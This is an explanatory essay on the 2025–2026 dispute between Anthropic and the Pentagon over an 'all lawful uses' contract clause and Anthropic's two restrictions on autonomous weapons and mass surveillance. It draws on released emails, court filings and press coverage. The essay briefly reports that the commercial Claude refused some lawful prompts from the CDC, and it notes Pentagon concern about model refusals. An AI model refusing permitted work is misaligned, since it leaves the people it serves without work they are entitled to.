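# "All lawful uses" against Anthropic's two use restrictions: the contract dispute in the Pentagon emails

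## The parties, the contract and the release of the emails

From late 2025 to March 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic negotiated over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its limits for military customers but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides had not agreed by 27 February 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems on national security grounds. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit led to the release of the emails in which its chief executive and a senior Pentagon official had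 argued over the terms.

Since an executive order of September 2025, the administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War. Most of the court papers also use the new name, so "DoW" in a quotation means the same body as "DoD" or "the Pentagon".

### Claude and Claude Gov

Seven former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Claude, which it launched in March 2023, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns in language from massive datasets and uses them to generate replies to what a user types. Given access to tools, it can also act as an agent, searching for information, running code and working through a task with little supervision. Such models sometimes state false things with confidence, and because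 they sample their replies from a probability distribution, they can give different answers to the same question. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, describes both weaknesses, and they matter to the company's argument about weapons.

Claude first reached the military through other companies. US intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, on Amazon Web Services infrastructure and through contractors such as Palantir, a data-analysis firm that built Claude into its work on classified networks. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for US national security customers, also on partners' platforms. Anthropic announced these models in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying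 they could run in top secret environments.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Claude Gov refuses less often than ordinary Claude when a user gives it classified material. It is also better at reading intelligence and defense documents, working in languages that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model rather than a tailored version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

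After an 18-month review, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest federal cloud-security authorizations for unclassified and controlled unclassified work.

Anthropic and the Pentagon made their first direct agreement in July 2025. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company what Anthropic described as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling. Anthropic was to help the department find uses for AI and then build prototypes, some tuned on the department's data. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling.

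The Pentagon was already using Claude through partner platforms, on terms those partners had accepted, when it and Anthropic began to quarrel over a further agreement, which they never signed. Many accounts are therefore a little misleading when they treat "the $200 million contract" as the document at stake. By February 2026, according to press reports that Anthropic cites, Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

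### The usage policy and the two restrictions

A usage policy is the part of an AI company's terms in which the customer agrees not to use the model for listed purposes. The policy is separate from the model's training, which shapes what Claude will answer, so a customer can break the policy without Claude refusing.

Judge Rita Lin described the policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov contains a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change an answer.

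Anthropic's commercial policy forbids, among many other things, selling illegal drugs, human trafficking, exploiting software vulnerabilities, designing weapons, and surveilling people without their consent. A military customer could do little with Claude on those terms, and Anthropic began making exceptions early. When it put two Claude 3 models on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that selected agencies could use them for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation campaigns, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations stayed in force.

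The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on an adversary's computer systems. Anthropic had been willing to move a long way from its commercial terms, but the two restrictions remained in every revision. The District Court treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon's version had contained them "at all times".

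The wording of the two restrictions varies between documents. Anthropic's complaint refers to "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" and "surveillance of Americans en masse". Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued on 27 February, refers to "fully autonomous weapons" and "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans". The emails usually refer to both restrictions as the "redlines". Anthropic uses these phrases interchangeably, though their meanings could differ. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could cover more than the weapon itself, and "human oversight" could mean less than a decision on every strike. Journalists have often shortened the second restriction to "domestic surveillance", and omitting "mass" makes Anthropic's demand sound broader than it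 was.

Anthropic also maintains that its general usage policy has always forbidden both uses. This claim is most plausible if one reads the two uses as falling under the older, broader bans on weapons design and on surveillance without consent. On that reading, the two restrictions are what remained of the commercial rules after Anthropic removed most of them for the military.

Anthropic wrote in the complaint that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions", meaning the two use restrictions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to Hegseth on 23 March, dated the agreement to July 2025, but her two sources for this are Anthropic's own lawsuit and a news report on the July awards. Judge Lin was more cautious. She found that the partners who ran the platforms had accepted the policy, that the Pentagon used Claude on those platforms while the restrictions were in force,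 and that it had not regarded the restrictions as a security risk before the dispute. So the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for some time, which is somewhat weaker than having negotiated and signed them.

### GenAI.mil and "all lawful uses"

The arrangement came under strain during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. The talks started in fall 2025. Hegseth announced the platform that December with Google's Gemini as the first model, according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. During the talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a new clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

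A usage policy prohibits the uses it lists, even legal ones. An all-lawful-uses clause replaces that list and limits the customer only to what statutes, regulations, treaties and the Constitution allow. For most items on Anthropic's list, the change made little difference to the company, and Anthropic agreed to it. The two restrictions covered uses that Anthropic thought the law might permit but that it did not want Claude to carry out.

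Later in 2025 the demand widened. Anthropic says that a negotiation about one new platform, GenAI.mil, "morphed into" one about every present and future deployment of Claude at the Pentagon, and that the department sent partial contract language to that effect. This raised the stakes for both sides, because if the talks had covered only GenAI.mil, the Pentagon could have left Claude off that platform and kept it on the classified networks under the old terms.

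The term has several interchangeable versions. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which made the clause standard for the department's AI contracts, uses "any lawful use". *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reported on 26 February that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written "for all lawful purposes" in a post. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) uses the same phrase and reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept it.

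Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the company's side of the emails. He also argues publicly about AI policy, and the court file includes both his emails and a long essay he published in January 2026, which has a passage on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, wrote for the Pentagon. He is a former Uber executive, and his financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, which competes with Anthropic for the department's business.

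Hegseth set the policy that Michael was negotiating under, and he met Amodei in person on 24 February 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended. She had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama and then at the payments company Stripe, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. She matters here mainly as a witness, because her sworn statement is the fullest account of what Hegseth told the company that day.

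### How the emails became public

Anthropic filed its complaint in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, along with a separate petition in the federal appeals court in Washington. A federal agency whose decision is challenged in this way must give the court an administrative record, the documents it puts forward as the basis for the decision. On 10 June, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked the court to order the government to complete that record. The emails appeared in a filing late on Tuesday 30 June. It is unclear whether Anthropic's motion prompted their release.

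The Wall Street Journal published the story first, on 2 July. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reproduced messages and added some background, including that Amodei's illness in December had helped set the talks back. Gizmodo followed the same day with *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026), which included the full 346-page court document. Dellinger's commentary openly sides with Amodei. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) appeared a day later and quotes much the same few lines. These last two articles quote very little of the correspondence, which fills the first 46 pages of the administrative record.

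Even the full 46 pages are incomplete. The earliest email dates from 4 December 2025, after the Pentagon had made its demand and Anthropic had given some answer. The only sources for that opening round are the statements that Anthropic's executives later swore for the court. The pages also omit the last known email, which Michael sent on the morning of 4 March 2026 and which Judge Lin cites from a separate exhibit. This omission is a reason for caution about the whole file, since the government compiled the administrative record while defending a decision.

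The spoken exchanges are harder to reconstruct. Michael described the negotiating meeting of 4 December in a declaration dated 24 March, more than three months later and with the lawsuit under way. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin found nothing else in the record to show that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The evidence for the 24 February meeting is Heck's declaration, which the government did not contest. The judge ruled on written evidence without a trial, so a fact counts as undisputed if the other side offered nothing against it, and no lawyer cross-examined Heck or Michael before a jury. Phone calls are known only where one of the two men mentioned them in writing.

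The record also contains little of what either side said internally. The Pentagon's main document is a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, which sets out the case for the designation. The District Court called the record "slim" and noted that this memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. Anthropic's side is represented by a message that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February, which is in the record only because the news site The Information obtained it and the government included the article. Neither document shows how Anthropic decided which restrictions to give up, or who at the Pentagon decided that two remaining restrictions were too many.

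## What the emails say, from December 2025 to March 2026

Amodei and Michael argued over the two restrictions by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, exchanging drafts of contract language. The Pentagon began by asking for no limits beyond the law. In the last email, Michael called the two sides "very close". Hegseth's formal finding against the company is dated the day before that email.

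### December and January: two concerns and a detailed proposal

On 4 December, the day of a negotiating meeting, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had two concerns about an all-lawful-uses contract: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes his reasoning from the first two pages of the record without giving a date, but the passage probably comes from this opening email. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, and that lawmakers had not drafted the current rules with such capabilities in mind. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

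These objections call for different contract terms. A ban based on unreliability can end once a model passes the right tests. Better models would not resolve the objection about the law, and might make it more pressing, since a more capable Claude would also be better at surveillance. Anthropic also worried about reliability in surveillance, because Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

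In the same two pages, Amodei offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if the department decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor. If the pages contain the December email, he made that offer at the start of the correspondence, well before anyone had set a deadline.

The talks then stalled for several weeks during the holidays and Amodei's illness. Meanwhile, Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January left Michael less room to bargain, because a contract that barred two lawful uses would have been hard to reconcile with it.

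Michael wrote again on 14 January, "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Dellinger takes this to mean that Michael hoped Anthropic was ready to accept the Pentagon's demands. The word "revised" might also mean that Anthropic had promised in December to reconsider. Each side thought the other had to explain a change. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, has a section on the usage restrictions headed "The Department's About-Face".

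Amodei replied the next day. Press summaries say he restated the two restrictions, but Judge Lin describes the reply as a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. Amodei wrote that the proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their "edge cases" (unusual situations where a system may behave unexpectedly) and "failure modes" (the ways it goes wrong). He said that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise in conducting operations.

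Amodei was presenting the restrictions as something like a manufacturer's warning. An engine maker can tell an air force not to run an engine above a certain temperature without claiming any say over where the aircraft fly. The comparison fits autonomous weapons fairly well but surveillance less well, because a large part of Amodei's objection to surveillance was to what the law allows, and knowing how Claude behaves gives Anthropic no special authority on that.

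The two men also discussed more routine problems. One email said the trouble over refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was "now almost resolved". The government's lawyers later cited this episode repeatedly in their briefs.

### February: "just not workable"

Michael rejected the proposal on 4 February. He called the guardrails "just not workable" and gave Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted. They were to agree on principles first, then draft legal language based on them. This order favored the Pentagon because the main principle it wanted was all lawful uses, and once Anthropic accepted that, it would have had little basis for requesting exceptions.

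He also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Dellinger thinks he was replying to an attempt by Amodei to distinguish the two. If so, Anthropic had been willing to narrow its ban on weapons. A contract with that distinction might have let Claude run a missile defense system but not choose targets for an attack.

Michael's objection is reasonable up to a point as a concern about drafting. The same drone can guard a base or strike one, and a commander may destroy a launcher to prevent an attack. The contract would have to specify who decides how to classify each use. But contracts often contain categories with unclear boundaries, and the parties could have listed particular systems instead. Michael was rejecting the category altogether, which left Anthropic to choose between banning all autonomous weapons and banning none.

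Amodei sent his next dated email at 10:27 p.m. on Sunday 15 February, copying Sarah Heck. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that republishes company emails from public records, reproduces its opening. The subject line was "Re: Thank you for the meeting and next steps", so the two sides had met again by then. Amodei thanked Michael for his last message and offered some clarifications, because "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language. Whether or not anyone had agreed on principles, lawyers were evidently already working on the text.

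Dellinger reports that Amodei also said the Pentagon's standard did not address his concern about surveillance, because US law permits some domestic surveillance and a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

By this time the negotiation was also taking place in the press. On the day of Amodei's email, Axios published a senior administration official's warning that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic. Three days earlier, Amodei had discussed AI in surveillance and weapons with the New York Times. In the emails, both men complained about "noise", and Amodei objected to public statements by "senior administration officials". He may have meant the Axios article, though other coverage from those weeks would also fit.

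### The Pentagon's last drafts before the deadline

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Pentagon officials sent what they called their "best and final offer" on the night of Wednesday the 25th, according to a CBS News report quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Amodei told Michael in an email that the department's proposed language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Dellinger dates the email to the day before Hegseth announced the designation, which makes it 26 February, so the language was probably from the final offer.

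Amodei publicly refused the same day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it requested. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's complaint that the new draft had made "virtually no progress" and that the department could disregard its safeguards "at will".

That complaint suggests that the draft did contain safeguards, so Amodei's phrase "completely remove" is best read as a judgment about the effect of the wording, not a report that the Pentagon had deleted both clauses. *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, an article in The Atlantic, describes Pentagon wording with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". If a contract says that the department will keep a person in control of a weapon "as appropriate", the department decides when control is appropriate, and Anthropic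 could hardly ever show that the department had broken the contract.

According to the same article, the Pentagon was then willing to remove those qualifiers, which was a real concession. But on the afternoon of the 27th, Anthropic learned that the department still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data collected from Americans. According to The Atlantic, this could include people's chatbot questions, search histories, GPS movements, and card transactions, all of which an analyst could cross-reference. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed.

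The Pentagon wanted to delete a limit on "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to the news site Circlo, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. The word "acquired" covers records that the department already has, however it obtained them. A contract could ban "mass surveillance" and still allow this analysis if the Pentagon took surveillance to mean only watching or collecting. For Anthropic the analysis was the main danger, because what a language model adds is the ability to read and connect far more records than human analysts could. Deleting the phrase would have removed much of the ban's practical effect.

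President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered". In public, the Pentagon had kept demanding all lawful uses, but in the drafts it had gone from refusing any separate limits to offering qualified ones, and then to dropping the qualifiers.

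### 4 March: "very close here"

The correspondence went on for several days after Hegseth's announcement, although Dellinger writes that the announcement "pretty much put an end to that whole negotiation". The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that Amodei was negotiating directly with Michael, who had publicly called him a "liar" with a "God complex" a few days before. At a Morgan Stanley event on 3 March, Amodei said that Anthropic and the department had "much more in common than we have differences".

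On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote that he had gone over Amodei's latest draft with the department's attorneys. He thanked Amodei for being fast and added, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached updated contract language, which he said he hoped would work because he was "running out of time".

Michael sent the email on 4 March, two days after he finished a memorandum that recommended action against Anthropic and called the company an "unacceptable" risk. Hegseth's letter giving formal notice of the designation was dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it on the same day as Michael's email. Michael may have thought that a signed contract could still undo the designation, or he may have been using the time pressure to get better terms. Judge Lin found the email "difficult to square" with what Michael had written about the company in his memorandum.

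The claim that the two sides were close is also one negotiator's impression, and it is little evidence of how important the remaining gap was. On 27 February the two sides reportedly disagreed only over the analysis of bulk data, and that was enough to end the talks.

The Pentagon and Anthropic again failed to reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei then wrote in a blog post that the company had been having "productive conversations" with the department over the previous several days, about work that respected its "two narrow exceptions" and about a smooth transition if that proved impossible. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael answered on X that there was "no active" negotiation. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing the preceding days and Michael the present.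 But Michael's post gave no indication that he had sent Anthropic new contract language that same week.

### The drafts side by side

The table lists the successive positions on each restriction. The last two rows are based on press accounts of the drafts as well as the emails.

| Stage | Lethal autonomous warfare | Mass surveillance of Americans | What the Pentagon could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
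| Usage policy already in force | Barred | Barred | Neither, even where the law allowed it |
| Pentagon's demand, from fall 2025 | No separate limit | No separate limit | Anything the law allowed |
| Anthropic's proposal, 15 January | Barred, possibly with room for defensive systems | Barred | Perhaps some autonomous defense, but no mass surveillance |
| Pentagon's offer, about 25 February | Apparently limited, with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" | Apparently limited, with similar qualifiers | Either use, whenever it judged that the limit did not apply |
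| Pentagon's position, 27 February | Apparently limited, without the qualifiers | Limited, but with analysis of bulk data allowed | Run large collections of Americans' data through Claude |

The drafts changed more on weapons than on surveillance. In January and early February the two men were arguing about kinds of weapon, but by the end the reported sticking point was data. This is a little surprising, given how much of the public argument was about autonomous weapons. One possible reason is that the Pentagon was already saying it did not want such weapons, so a clause on them would have required it to give up relatively little. On 26 February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He also disclaimed any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But the Pentagon could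 accept a ban on "mass surveillance" and still want to analyze bulk data, if it did not consider that analysis mass surveillance.

### What each side gave up, and the offers to help with a transition

Anthropic made its largest concession early, when it agreed to drop most of its usage policy for the Pentagon, and this left it with less to trade later. It seems to have offered some flexibility on defensive weapons. Michael recalls that it also offered exceptions to a restriction if the department called to ask for permission. He came to treat that offer as a demand for control. Anthropic did not give up either restriction entirely.

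The Pentagon's concessions came late and concerned only wording. It put limits into a draft, agreed to remove the qualifiers that weakened them, and sent a further version after its own deadline had passed. If the contract also contained a general clause allowing all lawful uses, the effect of these concessions would have depended on which clause the parties agreed would prevail. Limits that gave way to the general clause would have added nothing to the law. Limits that overrode it would have given Anthropic what it wanted, but the Pentagon could not have accepted them without making an exception to Hegseth's memorandum.

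Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin cites two places in the emails for this, as well as Heck's sworn statement. Amodei made the offer publicly on 26 February, when he promised to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions" and to keep Claude available for as long as the department required. Hegseth's order the next day set a limit of six months.

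Under the offer, Claude would be available during the transition only on the "expansive terms" that Anthropic had proposed, so the two restrictions would have stayed in place. The Pentagon would have kept its existing tools for a while, but it would not have gained the uses it was asking for. It could, however, have refused Anthropic's terms without suddenly losing Claude. In its April appeal brief, Anthropic likewise wrote that the department "may choose its contractors" and that the company had never disputed this.

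### What was already public before 30 June

Most of the outline was known before the emails came out. By mid-February the press had reported the two restrictions and the demand for all lawful uses, and it reported the final offer as soon as the Pentagon sent it. Amodei had publicly explained why he refused and offered a transition. The 4 March email was also public, as an exhibit to the summary judgment papers. Anthropic had filed its motion on 10 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

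The June release added the private arguments and their dates. It shows that Amodei was defending the restrictions by pointing to how Claude behaves by 15 January, almost two months before Anthropic sued, so the company's lawyers did not invent that argument for the case. The emails also show Michael dismissing the guardrails on 4 February, while Anthropic was still sending proposals and before anyone had given it a deadline.

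## The Pentagon's case for all lawful uses

When Michael called Anthropic's guardrails unworkable in February, he was applying a department-wide policy that Hegseth had set a few weeks earlier. Hegseth gave little argument for the policy when he announced it, and Pentagon officials and their allies supplied most of the reasoning later in interviews, posts and testimony.

### The memorandum of 9 January

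Hegseth's six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), is mostly about speed. He wants an "AI-first" military and sets up seven projects to lead the effort, including GenAI.mil and a network of AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he tells Michael's office to set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

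In the order on contracts, on the fifth page, Hegseth writes that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The same paragraph rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'". Hegseth gives the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. That seems to include contracts with companies that build someone else's model into their own product, as Palantir does with Claude. Hegseth does not say whether officials must reopen existing contracts.

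The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the order also covers technical safeguards, such as a model's refusals. If she is right, complying would have required both deleting the two restrictions from a contract and stopping Claude from refusing lawful requests. Michael had a related worry about bias from training, which a contract clause would not remove. Semafor quotes him saying on the All-In podcast in March that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from its maker's culture and "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it trains Claude to follow.

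The memorandum's main justification is a race with America's adversaries. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. He treats usage policies as a source of delay, like slow certification and disputes over data. That is a fair complaint about a long list of prohibitions that staff must check before starting work, but it is less convincing against two bans on things the department said it had no interest in doing.

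In a speech three days later, Hegseth came closer to the argument his officials would make. He said responsible AI meant truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department", according to a law firm's note on LexBlog. The department had not yet published the wording of its standard clause.

### Elected officials and private terms

In February, Michael made the argument from democratic authority to a few reporters at a microelectronics meeting. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and the department complies. He called it "not democratic" for one company to dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

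If the military misuses a model, Congress can call Hegseth to testify, courts can rule against him, and voters can turn against the president's party at the next election. Voters have no comparable power over Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, relies heavily on this difference. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. On 28 August, the day after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, the institute's senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* that the terms of war belong with "those most accountable to the American people". Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a company that makes itself part of military systems and keeps what he calls a "private veto" over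 lawful operations. Anthropic disputes that description.

The Pentagon can make this argument without wanting the uses that Anthropic banned. In the 26 February post where he said the department did not want either use, Parnell also said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reports. An official can oppose mass surveillance and still think that a supplier should not be the one to forbid it.

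Some critics of military AI share part of the premise. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, warns against counting on "one corporate hero" to keep the government from using AI for war or surveillance, because such barriers do not last. But his conclusion that American democratic structures urgently need renovation does not support relying on the limits Congress has set so far.

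I think the weak step in the Pentagon's case is the claim that a supplier's terms lie outside democratic control. The terms bind the Pentagon only if one of its officials accepts them, and that official answers to Hegseth and, through him, to the president, so an elected government still decides whether to accept the limits.

Congress has also required agencies for over thirty years to buy commercial technology as far as practicable, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). These purchases traditionally use commercial terms, and agencies add only the clauses that a law or executive order requires or that fit standard commercial practice. The trade associations represent companies that sell to the government, so they have an interest in this reading. A general preference for commercial terms also does not oblige the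 Pentagon to accept any particular one. Still, this requirement makes it hard to call private terms an intrusion on Congress.

Congress did not vote for the all-lawful-uses clause either; it comes from a cabinet secretary's memorandum. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules for the industry because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and wants Congress and the courts to settle the questions instead. Thayer had similarly written in March, in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026), that the conversation about surveillance was "better had in Congress".

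The Pentagon has a stronger case when it depends on one supplier. In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so officials could not give a barred task to another frontier model. Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objects to leaving operational control to a "private permission structure", which is a reasonable fear when there is only one supplier. Adding other suppliers would also have reduced the problem, provided they did not all ban the same things.

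### Planning around disputed terms

Michael's second argument is practical. He took over the department's AI work in August 2025, read the existing contracts, and found what he calls 25 pages of things he could not do. He told Pirate Wires (2026) in March that these included planning kinetic strikes, which are attacks that use physical force, such as missile strikes.

In the talks he put hypothetical cases to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, too many for people to shoot down. In another, a hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic was open to exceptions for both, but he did not want to negotiate exceptions one at a time. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said.

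He later told much the same story on the Ruthless podcast. The military blogger CDR Salamander published a transcript on 31 August in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* and took Michael's side. The blogger had served at the headquarters of the international force in Kabul, and the 25 pages reminded him of "national caveats", the limits that allied governments placed on their own troops in Afghanistan. In his example, a planner has 2,500 soldiers in a district but can send only 100 of them into combat.

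The comparison gives a good sense of the problems restrictions cause. But planners in Kabul knew which troops could fight, and the coalition kept the others anyway. A restriction is more dangerous if nobody is sure what it covers, and Thayer calls Anthropic's prohibitions "extremely vague". He has a point, because Anthropic described them in several ways that could differ in meaning. An officer needs to know before a drone attack whether defending against it counts as "lethal autonomous warfare".

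Better drafting could have dealt with much of this, for example by defining the terms or listing permitted systems. "Lawful" is imprecise too, and lawyers often disagree about whether a strike or a search is legal. The practical difference is who settles the disagreement. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, as Tillipman notes, the government interprets the law first and is often the only one interpreting it at the moment of use.

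A commander can therefore get an answer from the department's own lawyers and act on it. How much others should trust that answer depends on how free those lawyers are to say no. Hegseth told Fox News in February 2025 that he wanted department lawyers who give sound advice on the Constitution and don't set out to be "roadblocks", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's* (2026).

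Michael's most striking examples also come largely from terms that Anthropic had agreed to drop. He told a Senate subcommittee that the terms barred battlefield management, targeting an adversary's military infrastructure, directing interceptors and developing weapons, according to a transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision to Brand*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. He was describing the policy still in force on the existing systems. In the negotiations, Anthropic had given up everything except the two restrictions, and it says it had agreed to missile defense. The 25 pages explain very well why the Pentagon wanted new terms in fall 2025, but much less about why it could not accept the two restrictions that remained in February.

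### One clause for every vendor

A better reason for refusing even two exceptions is that the Pentagon wants to switch easily between models. Michael told the senators that the ranking of AI companies changes every few months and that he would have wanted several providers whatever happened with Anthropic. If each vendor had its own list of banned uses, replacing one model with another could put an established task in breach of contract. A standard clause avoids that risk and means staff don't have to remember which model they can use for what.

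Exceptions could also spread to other companies. If Anthropic won its two, employees at its competitors would probably press for the same ones, and there might soon be no leading American company willing to sell the Pentagon a model for those uses. A handful of firms would then have ruled out uses that Congress had not prohibited. I find this the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's case, though none of the officials put it this way.

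Michael instead told the subcommittee that "every single one" of the other major AI companies had accepted the terms, naming Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, and argued that this showed the terms "weren't unreasonable". Senator Mark Kelly asked how many had agreed after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. "They were all after," Michael replied, and he acknowledged that OpenAI might have seen an opportunity. Companies that have just watched a competitor lose its government business have a strong reason to sign, so their agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

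The timing may have been better for the Pentagon than Michael suggested. A Washington Post report from the end of February, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, cites officials who said the other leading companies had already accepted the policy for unclassified work. They said xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. Google, OpenAI and xAI did not comment.

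The standard may also reach civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted an AI clause in February 2026. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations when they supply AI to the government. Tillipman reports that the draft would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and bar systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies".

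### The Pentagon's acceptance of the restrictions in 2025

The Pentagon used Claude under both restrictions throughout 2025. Michael blames this on the Biden officials who signed the first agreements, calling them "asleep at the wheel". That is only partly fair, because Hegseth already led the department when it began using Claude Gov and when it made its own agreement with Anthropic.

New officials are entitled to change a policy, and the Pentagon had a reason to change this one. Michael told the Senate that the department's use of AI was still "very nascent" and that officials had looked at Anthropic's contract and concluded "We can't grow with that provider". A ban on autonomous warfare has little effect while a model is summarizing documents, but it becomes more restrictive once the department wants the model to help run a battle.

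The history is more damaging to the argument from principle. If it is undemocratic for a supplier to forbid a lawful use, it was also undemocratic in July 2025, yet nobody at the Pentagon seems to have thought so then. Michael himself did not treat the terms as intolerable from the start. In his memorandum of 2 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had escalated from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation", and he listed terms going "beyond what is in the law" as the first thing that raised it.

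### Limits in other suppliers' contracts

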